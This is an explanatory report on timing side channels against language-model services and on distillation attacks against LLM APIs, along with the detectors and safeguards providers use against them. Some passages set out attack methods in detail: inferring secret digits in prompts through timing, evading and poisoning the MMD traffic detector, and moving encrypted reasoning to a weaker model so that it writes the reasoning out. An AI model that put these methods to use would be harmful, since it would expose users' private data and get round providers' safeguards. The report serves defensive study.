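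Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, tested whether an eavesdropper could tell these two requests apart. They first sent both requests to the service to learn the usual timing pattern for each, then classified new replies by their timing. They were right 94.7% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was 60% at first because the service sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Using packet size to work out how many tokens each packet contained raised accuracy to 100%.

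Choosing between two known requests is much easier than identifying an arbitrary one. In a more realistic test on the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time after one message. They could identify the language of the reply, out of ten, about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The timing patterns changed as companies updated their systems. An attack trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing after about a month, while attacks on Claude worked throughout.

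An attacker who can add text to a user's prompt can learn more. Suppose the prompt contains a secret number, and the attacker can append a question and time the reply but can't read it. The attacker asks whether the first digit is 7, in wording so awkward that the small model always drafts "no". The next token arrives quickly if the large model accepts that draft, but takes longer if the large model rejects it because the answer is "yes". The attacker can repeat this for other digits and positions.

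Carlini and Nasr used another language model to find suitable wording for the question. Their plain version revealed whether the guess was right only 56.2% of the time, but after ten rounds of rephrasing the figure was 97.2%. They tested the attack on models they ran themselves. It requires an unusual attacker, such as a company whose research tool passes users' private text to another company's model. They told OpenAI about the timing leaks in January 2024 and Anthropic in April 2024.

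The length of a reply can leak information even without speculative decoding. A language model produces tokens at a fairly steady rate, so the total time shows roughly how many there were. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used this to identify the language a person was translating into. This works because models split some languages into more tokens than others. A 300-byte reply might contain 75 tokens in one language and 150 in another, which would take 1.5 seconds and 3 seconds at 20 ms per token. An eavesdropper who can see both the size and the duration of a reply can estimate the bytes per token and match this to a language.

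Zhang and colleagues used response times from remote servers to identify the language with an average precision of 76% to 83%, depending on the model. They also attacked services that classify a text and explain the decision, which can leak the class because explanations for some classes tend to be longer. They inferred the class correctly 74.7% of the time against GPT-4o over the internet.

Packet sizes can reveal the text more directly. When a service sends each token in its own packet, the packet's size can show the token's length in characters, which earlier researchers used to guess the words in a reply. Carlini and Nasr say that the affected services had all fixed this leak, but that their own attack still worked. *Whisper Leak*, published by Microsoft researchers in 2025, extended traffic analysis to identifying a prompt's topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets.

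Shared prompt caches can leak information between customers. A service can save the calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words, so the second reply starts sooner. If all customers share the cache, an attacker can submit a guess, such as "Draft a letter telling staff at the Leeds clinic that it will close", and measure the delay before the first token. A quick start suggests that someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Chenchen Gu and co-authors audited commercial services for this problem in 2025 and found evidence that several of them shared caches between customers.

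An attacker can't easily average out the noise by repeating a guess, because the first attempt puts the guessed prompt into the cache. Repeats will then be fast whether or not somebody else sent the prompt, until the service deletes the saved calculations. The attack therefore works best on long openings, where the cache saves a lot of time.

### What input checks miss and what they can reveal

Input validation does little against these attacks because the queries don't need to be malformed or unusual. A single word, for example, is a normal query for a redaction service. An eavesdropper may learn the service's timing patterns by sending only ordinary requests, and the victim's query is legitimate. The leak comes from how the service processes a valid input, so no rule about the input can prevent it.

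A query monitor could still detect attempts to strengthen a weak signal, such as thousands of repetitions of the same word or an image that contains the same object 49 times. But the attacker could spread the repetitions over many accounts, and the eavesdropper does not need to repeat anything through the victim's account.

Validation can also create a timing leak of its own. None of the studies in this section measured the difference between accepted and rejected inputs, so this is an inference from how such a service would work. Suppose a service runs its checks in order and stops as soon as one fails:

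| Outcome | Response time (invented) |
|---|---|
| The format check rejects the query | 2 ms |
| The check for resemblance to the training data rejects it | 15 ms |
| The search of past queries rejects it | 45 ms |
| The model answers | 200 ms |

Even if the service returns the same error message each time, the attacker can use response times to work out which check failed. With 20 ms of noise, distinguishing the first two outcomes would take about 41 measurements of each, while distinguishing a rejection from an answer would take only one. The attacker could then adjust the queries until they passed the format check, then the resemblance check, and so on.

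If the service openly refuses a query, the refusal reveals the overall verdict, and timing adds only the reason. Timing matters more when a defence hides its verdict by giving a wrong answer. With Adaptive Misinformation, for example, if an engineer saved time by running the second, misleading model only for suspicious queries, those queries would take longer and the attacker could discard the answers to them. To avoid this, the service would have to run both models for every query.

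Measurements show a similar problem in a defence that deliberately delays queries. In one version of the proof-of-work scheme by Dziedzic and colleagues, an attacker who knew how long each puzzle would take could pick out the queries that the defence classified as harmless, and so avoid nearly all of the delay.

### Removing the gap

The best remedy is usually to remove the cause of the timing variation. Shukla and colleagues made PyTorch's pooling step run in constant time with two added lines of code and no loss of accuracy. For spaCy, Ali and colleagues suggest turning off vocabulary updates during training, so that the vocabulary table never stores the private words. Neither remedy adds an artificial delay, but each fixes only one source of leakage. Ali and colleagues' tests with repeated queries suggest that other parts of spaCy would still be slower on unfamiliar words.

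Hardware is harder to change. Intel confirmed the findings of Kalyanapu and colleagues, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that addresses the most serious variants. The researchers would prefer to power down the calculation unit whenever the processor switches between programs, so that one program can't measure another's use of it. They estimate that this would increase power consumption by 2% to 12%, depending on how often the processor switches.

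If an operator can't remove the cause of a timing difference, it can hold each answer until a fixed deadline. For spaCy, a 5 ms deadline would hide the difference between 2.08 and 2.44 ms but roughly double the response time. Any answer that missed the deadline could still leak information. Deadlines work badly for multi-exit networks, because making every query wait as long as the slowest one removes the speed advantage of stopping early.

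Ali and colleagues tried a method with less overhead, which delays only the words that were in the training data, by the average difference in time between them and words that were not. (The paper gives this difference as 36 ms in one place, but its averages imply 0.36 ms.) The AUC fell close to 0.5. The method depends on both groups having the same spread of times, and the operator has to measure the averages again whenever the software or hardware changes.

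Random delays are less efficient, because the attacker can average them out. If the network already adds 20 ms of noise, a random delay of 0 to 69 ms adds about as much again. This slows honest customers' queries by 35 ms on average, but only doubles the number of measurements the attacker needs. To make the attack ten times as long, the random delays would have to range up to about 208 ms, or 104 ms on average.

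Li and colleagues' defence, TimeGuard, prevents simple averaging by giving the same input the same delay each time. It calculates a hash of the input, combines it with a secret key, and uses the result to choose the delay. If t is the normal time for the exit and I is a random draw from a bell curve centred on t, the customer gets the answer after

t′ = t + |t − I|

The extra delay averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the curve. With a large enough standard deviation, the attack did no better than one that ignored timing, and the network kept part of its speed advantage.

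For data other than images, TimeGuard uses a hash that changes completely if the input changes at all. An attacker could change an income from $40,000 to $40,001, which would usually leave the exit the same but produce a new random delay. The attacker could then average the timings over many such variants. The image version uses a hash designed to tolerate small changes, which should make this attack harder.

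For language models, Carlini and Nasr recommend sending tokens at a constant rate. If no token is ready, the service sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it sends only one. They measured the trade-off between delay and extra traffic:

| Interval between messages | Extra delay | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | almost none | 50% to 300% |
| 80 ms | 4 to 13 ms per token | less than 10% |

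At the slower rate, a reply of 500 tokens would take an extra 2 to 6.5 seconds. Text uses little bandwidth, so many operators could probably use the faster rate. All the messages also have to be the same size, or an eavesdropper could pick out the empty ones.

A constant rate doesn't hide the length of the reply, since a stream of 500 tokens still lasts longer than one of 100. The service can hide the length by sending empty messages after the reply until the total reaches a multiple of, for example, 200 tokens. Replies of 130 and 190 tokens then look the same, and the service sends about 100 empty messages per reply on average. The user can read the text before the padding ends, but a service that delivers the whole reply at once would have to delay it instead. Zhang and colleagues also propose changing how the model splits text into tokens and how prompts ask for explanations, so that the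 lengths differ less.

Separate caches stop customers from detecting one another's prompts through faster replies, but they make the service repeat calculations. If 1,000 customers use the same 2,000-token opening, the service processes 2,000 tokens with a shared cache and 2 million with separate caches. The operator can avoid some of this repetition by sharing only openings that it has published itself, such as standard instructions. If each company has one cache, an employee can still test what a colleague has asked, so a service that handles personnel or medical matters may need a cache for each user.

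## Monitoring language-model traffic for distillation, 2025 to 2026

A language-model service can reject far fewer inputs as invalid than a service that scores loan applications, which can reject a record with no income or an age of 400. The language-model service accepts free text, so a question, a page of code and a string of random letters are all well-formed inputs. The operator can limit the length of a prompt and check the settings sent with it, but an attacker can easily pass both checks.

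Checking whether a prompt resembles ordinary traffic doesn't help much, because distillers request the same kinds of work as other customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a prompt similar to ones that distillers sent to its model, Claude, with instructions to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". An analyst at an insurance company could easily write the same prompt. Anthropic says the pattern became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

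Distillers particularly want the model's reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. This text shows how the model breaks a problem into steps and corrects its mistakes, so another model can learn more from it than from the answer alone. Companies usually hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI models, described five common distillation methods in February 2026. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) warns that people also use each method for harmless reasons, which makes detection difficult. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

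| What a distiller does | Who else might do it |
|---|---|
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning on hard problems | A student learning to solve them |
| Asks the model to criticise and improve a chain of reasoning | A mathematician checking a proof |
| Asks for a grade and a full account of how the model chose it | A teacher marking essays |
| Sends the same prompts to two models, then trains one until its answers pass for the other's | A company comparing two suppliers, at least in the first step |
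| Collects a large set of prompts and answers | A software firm preparing test data |

Training a model on another model's answers can be legitimate. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that some providers, including OpenAI, sell distillation tools to business customers. A monitor therefore has to distinguish unauthorised distillation from both ordinary work and distillation that the provider allows.

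### Comparing a window of traffic with honest traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, by Shuze Liu, Qianwen Guo and Yushun Dong, presents a detector that tests whether a window of 1,500 queries, taken as a group, differs from the service's past honest traffic. The detector does not classify single prompts. The window can come from one account, several accounts or the whole service.

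The detector first turns every query into a list of numbers called an embedding. It uses a sentence encoder, a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. It then compares the window with a sample of 1,500 honest queries using MMD, the measure of distance between two sets of samples that VarDetect applied to images:

MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

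Here the x values are the embeddings of the m honest queries, and the y values are those of the n queries in the window. The first two sums leave out comparisons of a query with itself. The function k measures how similar two embeddings are:

k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖²/(2h²))

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by h. The team bases h on the typical distance between honest queries, then averages the results for 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times that value.

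The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. Suppose the average similarity within the honest sample is 0.60. If the window contains ordinary traffic, the other two averages will also be close to 0.60, and the score will be close to 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = 0. If the window contains thousands of variations on one task, the average might be 0.80 within the window and 0.55 between the sets. The score is then 0.60 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.30.

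The detector repeats the comparison with 20 random samples of honest queries and raises an alarm if the average score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator compares pairs of honest samples 1,000 times and takes the value that 95% of the scores fall below. This requires no examples of attacks. The measured false positive rate was much lower than 5%, probably because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

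Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. They also adapted several earlier detectors to use the same embeddings and windows, and calibrated them only on honest queries. These included PRADA, which tests the distances between a customer's queries, and SEAT, which looks for queries that resemble each other. Another method, Mahalanobis distance, measures how far queries lie from the average honest query, relative to the normal spread of honest queries. The last four columns show how often each detector raised an alarm when attack queries made up a given share of the window.

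| Detector | Honest windows flagged | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The older detectors did far worse without the adaptations. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms were useless for telling the two apart. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers.

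The rates in the table are per window of 1,500 queries. A service with 10 million queries a day would fill about 6,700 windows, so MMD would raise about 20 false alarms a day, adapted PRADA about 490 and adapted SEAT about 910. A team could investigate 20 alarms a day, although an alarm doesn't show which queries in the window are suspicious.

### Why small shares are hard to detect

The detector's weakness at a 5% share follows from the formula. If a share ρ of the window consists of attack queries and the rest is ordinary traffic, the expected score is

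ρ² × the score for a window of pure attack traffic

In the example above, pure attack traffic scored 0.30. Traffic that was 10% attack queries would score 0.003 on average, and traffic that was 5% attack queries would score 0.00075, so halving the attacker's share cuts the average score to a quarter.

A larger window helps because the random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the window's size. In a test on five of the pairings, the detector caught only 4.8% of attacks at a 10% share and 1.2% at a 5% share with windows of 100 queries, but 93.6% and 74.4% with windows of 1,500. By the same reasoning, catching a 1% share as reliably as a 10% share would take a window about 100 times as large, or 150,000 queries. But a window that large would make the detector more sensitive to harmless changes, such as a burst of questions about an election.

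The operator could lower the threshold instead. In the same five-pairing test, moving it from the 95th percentile to the 90th raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, but it also raised false alarms from none to 1.6% of honest windows. The service with 10 million queries would get more than 100 false alarms a day at that rate.

The normal traffic used in the test probably made it easier than real monitoring. In most pairings, the normal queries came from datasets built for a specific task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, while the attackers used passages derived from Wikipedia, questions in the style of a reading-comprehension dataset, or medical questions. A monitor should be able to distinguish encyclopaedia articles from film reviews, but a general chatbot receives both every day, along with requests for code, recipes and legal advice. For the medical attack,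 the researchers did use medicine-related queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Khilar's tests on chatbot traffic produced less encouraging results for attacks spread over many accounts.

### An attacker who knows the test

Liu, Guo and Dong also tested attackers who tried to keep the MMD score low. They adapted an existing attack, MeaeQ, which copied a model that classifies film reviews. In one variation the attacker avoided queries that would raise the score, and in the other the attacker chose queries closer to honest traffic.

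| Choice of queries | Caught at a 5% share | Caught at 10% or more | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 84.0% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Avoids raising the score | 70.0% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Stays close to honest traffic | 78.0% | 100% | 67.1% |

Evasion lowered the quality of the copy by about nine percentage points and didn't fool the detector when attack queries made up a larger share of the traffic. However, the researchers tested only one attack on one model, and they acknowledged that a stronger attacker might search a larger pool of queries or paraphrase them. An attacker can also get a similar benefit by adding more cover queries, which costs money but doesn't make the copy worse.

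The detector also needs a record of legitimate traffic that contains no attack queries. In another test, the team added attack queries to this record and recalculated the threshold.

| Attack queries in the honest record | Honest windows flagged | Caught at a 5% share | Caught at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
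| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

With 5% contamination, the detector learned to treat windows with 5% attack queries as normal. It missed nearly all such windows and flagged most of the honest ones. It still caught every window of pure attack traffic, but an attacker who had been active before the operator set the threshold could avoid detection by keeping attack queries at the same share of traffic.

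An operator can reduce the risk of an attacker contaminating its record of normal traffic by starting the record with traffic from customers it trusts and checking new traffic before adding it. It still has to update the record as honest customers' habits change, and each update gives a slow attacker another chance to contaminate it.

### The campaigns reported in February 2026

Providers began describing real distillation campaigns in detail at about the same time. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

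On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Coordinated timing, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
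| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis and use of software tools | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek collected reasoning by giving Claude finished answers and asking it to imagine and write out the thinking behind them. The result can serve as training data even if it isn't the reasoning Claude used. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A company can use such grades as rewards when it trains its own model by reinforcement learning.

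Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. But it identified the companies mainly from network addresses, request metadata (information sent with a prompt, such as technical details of the sender's software) and reports from other firms. Karchmer's limit on observational defences doesn't apply to this kind of evidence. MiniMax also exposed itself by redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

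The post describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips, a policy it already supported. That is a reason to want independent confirmation, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

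### How few queries each account sends

The next table includes two later campaigns. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers this report and OpenAI's account of an operation in July. The last column is a simple division.

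| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation of Claude, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Moonshot's customer requests over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Extraction attempts on OpenAI's models, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

The average account in each of these cases sent too few queries to fill a 1,500-query window, and in the last two cases, too few to produce the 100 distances PRADA needs before it starts testing. But the differences behind these averages are large. Moonshot sent the 3.4 million exchanges reported in February through hundreds of accounts, so each must have sent thousands on average, which could have given a monitor of single accounts plenty of evidence.

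Combining all users' traffic in one window wouldn't solve the problem. The July attempts averaged 8,000 a day, so they would make up less than 5% of traffic on any service handling more than 160,000 requests a day.

A more promising approach is to link accounts by payment method, network address and timing, then test the linked accounts' queries together. If the group consists entirely of distillers, its traffic resembles the pure attack windows that the MMD detector always caught. The proxy networks make this harder by mixing in unrelated requests, which lowers the share of attack queries in the group.

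Moonshot's relaying is even harder to detect from the text. The prompts came from people who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, and were writing for their own purposes. A Russian article, Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), describes Anthropic's claim that Moonshot showed these users Claude's answers as Kimi's own and saved some of the conversations for training. Because the prompts were honest requests, a detector that compares them with honest traffic would find little difference.

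### Moving hidden reasoning between conversations

The campaign against OpenAI began on 1 July with a small number of requests. After the two busiest days, OpenAI found similar prompts from a group of more than 15,000 users, and it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI called the campaign an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", as quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but didn't know whether everyone involved was working together.

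One of the methods exploited the way services store reasoning during a conversation:

1. A customer asks a question. The model writes its reasoning, and the service encrypts it and sends the encrypted block to the customer's software with the answer.
2. The software returns the block with the customer's next message. The model can then continue from its earlier reasoning without the service having to store it.
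3. An attacker copies the block into a different conversation and asks the model there to write out what it contains.
4. The service decrypts the block for the model, as it normally would, and the model may then reveal the reasoning.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, released in August, showed that an attacker could give an encrypted block of reasoning from a provider's best model to a weaker model from the same provider. The weaker model then wrote out the reasoning in plain text, according to Tom's Hardware, so the attacker never had to break the encryption. The researchers had tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. Хакер lists their institutions as MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Snyk, and adds that the technique could expose private data. For example, a block from somebody else's conversation might contain reasoning about that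 person's medical history.

A strict input check works well on encrypted reasoning because a program can verify that an encrypted block belongs to a particular conversation without guessing anyone's purpose, whereas a prompt has no correct form to check. OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, tie the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. For example, if a customer asks for a tax calculation for 2025, gets an answer, and later changes "2025" to "2026" in the original question, the service discards the reasoning that followed it. The service also prevents older models with weaker protections from reading the new models' reasoning, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

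Anthropic introduced similar rules, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts opened since 31 August can't change certain parts of the earlier conversation. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning. Older Claude models can no longer read reasoning from the newer ones.

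These checks don't stop someone from asking a model to reveal its reasoning in its original conversation. To counter that, the companies train the model to refuse and use classifiers to look for extraction attempts.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

On 12 October, Anthropic announced that its new measures had cut the data collected in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%. According to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, this figure refers to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". It does not measure the share of attackers caught or include ordinary answers.

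The figure depends on Anthropic recognising extraction. Suppose distillers used to take 1 billion reasoning tokens a month, all of which Anthropic identified, and that it now identifies 10 million, a fall of 99%. If new methods take another 100 million tokens unnoticed, the real fall is 89%. KultureGeek points out that nobody has independently audited the result, and that it covers only Anthropic's own platform. Some distillers may have moved to another provider.

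Anthropic also reported a false positive rate below 0.1% for the classifier that blocks extraction attempts. If this is a rate per request, a business that sends 1 million ordinary requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked. Most alarms can still be false at this rate when attacks are rare, as in the earlier example of a million accounts.

The classifier works in two stages, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic had already used a two-stage design to stop Claude from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a first check that uses little computing power and examines the model's internal activity during every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. That earlier system adds about 1% to computing costs in total.

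If the distillation classifier follows the same design, the first stage can be oversensitive without blocking many honest requests. For example, if it flagged 5% of honest requests and the second stage wrongly confirmed one in 100 of those, the provider would block only 0.05% of honest requests. The second stage, which takes more compute, would run on about one request in 20.

Anthropic called its system "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons", but the two systems don't need to be equally reliable. A single answer about a weapon could do enormous harm, whereas a distiller needs many answers. A filter that lets through one attempt in 100 could therefore make distillation much harder, yet be dangerously weak against someone who needs only one answer.

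Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign. Since 24 September, it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, to make failed attempts expensive.

Charging for blocked requests can make distillation much more expensive. Suppose a request costs 1 cent, one extraction attempt in 500 succeeds, and a distiller wants 1 million examples of reasoning. The distiller would pay $10,000 if the provider charged only for successful attempts, and $5 million if it charged for all of them. This assumes that the distiller pays the bills, which isn't certain when the accounts are fraudulent.

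### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract reasoning and adapted their methods to the system's responses. OKDiario reports that OpenAI used six attacking models.

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
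| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are average success rates for attacks that OpenAI ran on its own models. Unlike Anthropic's result, they don't depend on recognising real distillers, because OpenAI knew which requests were attacks. But they cover only the methods that OpenAI's attackers tried, and real distillers may find others. They also don't measure how much reasoning anyone took from the live service.

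The first rate fell by a factor of 270 and the second by a factor of about 25. One likely reason for the difference is that the new rules on moving reasoning between conversations apply only to reasoning from earlier requests. Reasoning from the current request is already in the right conversation, so OpenAI has to rely on classifiers and the model's refusals. The test changed the model and the safeguards together, so it can't show how much each measure contributed.

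If these rates applied to single requests, 16,000 attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests would have succeeded about 8,600 times against the original safeguards and about 32 times against the new ones. The same number of attempts to extract reasoning from the current request would have succeeded about 3,700 and 140 times, respectively. The July campaign's real success rate is unknown, because OpenAI said only that the attempts were "not necessarily successful".

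OpenAI's classifiers inspect prompts and the model's output. They also check what the model sends to other software, because an attacker could ask the model to put its reasoning in a search query or a file instead of the answer. After the July campaign, OpenAI added checks that can hold back parts of a reply that might expose the model's reasoning.

OpenAI separately looks for groups of accounts working together. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and that the pace rose significantly over the summer. The increase might reflect more attacks, better detection or both. OpenAI's test results don't show how often the safeguards block honest customers, because they include no false positive rate and a system could score 0% by refusing every request.

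### Replies and outside evidence

The accused companies have said little in response to the detailed claims. Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to create its Kimi K3 model, but this was before the September reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too soon to say whether Moonshot had copied his company's models too. In October, Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Z.ai, of trying to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

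The August study on stolen reasoning is the strongest independent evidence about the defences. OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses were real, and the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the providers acknowledged their report. This supports the companies' claim to have blocked that method of attack. The study didn't test the classifiers or the detection of coordinated accounts, and it doesn't confirm Anthropic's figures of 90% to 99% or OpenAI's figure of 0.2%.

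Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat from rival models before they adopt new restrictions. The number of exchanges doesn't measure this contribution, because a company may collect millions of answers and gain little from them.

An OpenAI experiment offers some evidence on the value of hidden reasoning. The company trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy learned from the exact reasoning, and the other learned only from what a normal customer would see: the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the stronger model's interactions with software tools.

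After the first stage of training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OKDiario reports that after further training by reinforcement learning, it did better than the other copy only when both could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and did worse with less. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of skills useful in cyberattacks.

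The result also shows that a distiller can learn a lot from outputs that customers are supposed to see, which providers can't hide without making the service useless. Protecting the reasoning matters even less for a task such as translation, where the finished text is the most useful training data. A 99% fall in stolen reasoning could therefore leave a distiller with most of the data it needs for some purposes.

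### What honest customers pay

These defences place some burden on honest customers, because a request for a detailed explanation may look like an attempt to extract reasoning. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse to reveal their hidden reasoning while still explaining their answers, but the difference between the reasoning and the explanation can be small. For example, a student who wants to understand how the model solved an equation can send the same question as a distiller.

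Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, so a customer whose request is wrongly blocked may have to pay without receiving an answer. KultureGeek says Anthropic applies the charges where it estimates that its filters make errors less than 0.1% of the time. That figure is an average, and the error rate might be far higher for a customer with unusual work. For example, a company that tests how well language models explain their reasoning could send thousands of requests that resemble extraction attempts.

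The rules on moving reasoning forced some software developers to rewrite their programs, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Developers have ordinary reasons to edit an earlier part of a conversation, such as shortening it to save money or removing a customer's name. If the service then discards the reasoning that followed, the model has to continue without it.

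Genuine new customers may also face more checks. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because these were the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

The providers lose money too. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It expects to keep adjusting its defences, and Clubic reports that the company doesn't know how long the current ones will withstand new distillation methods.
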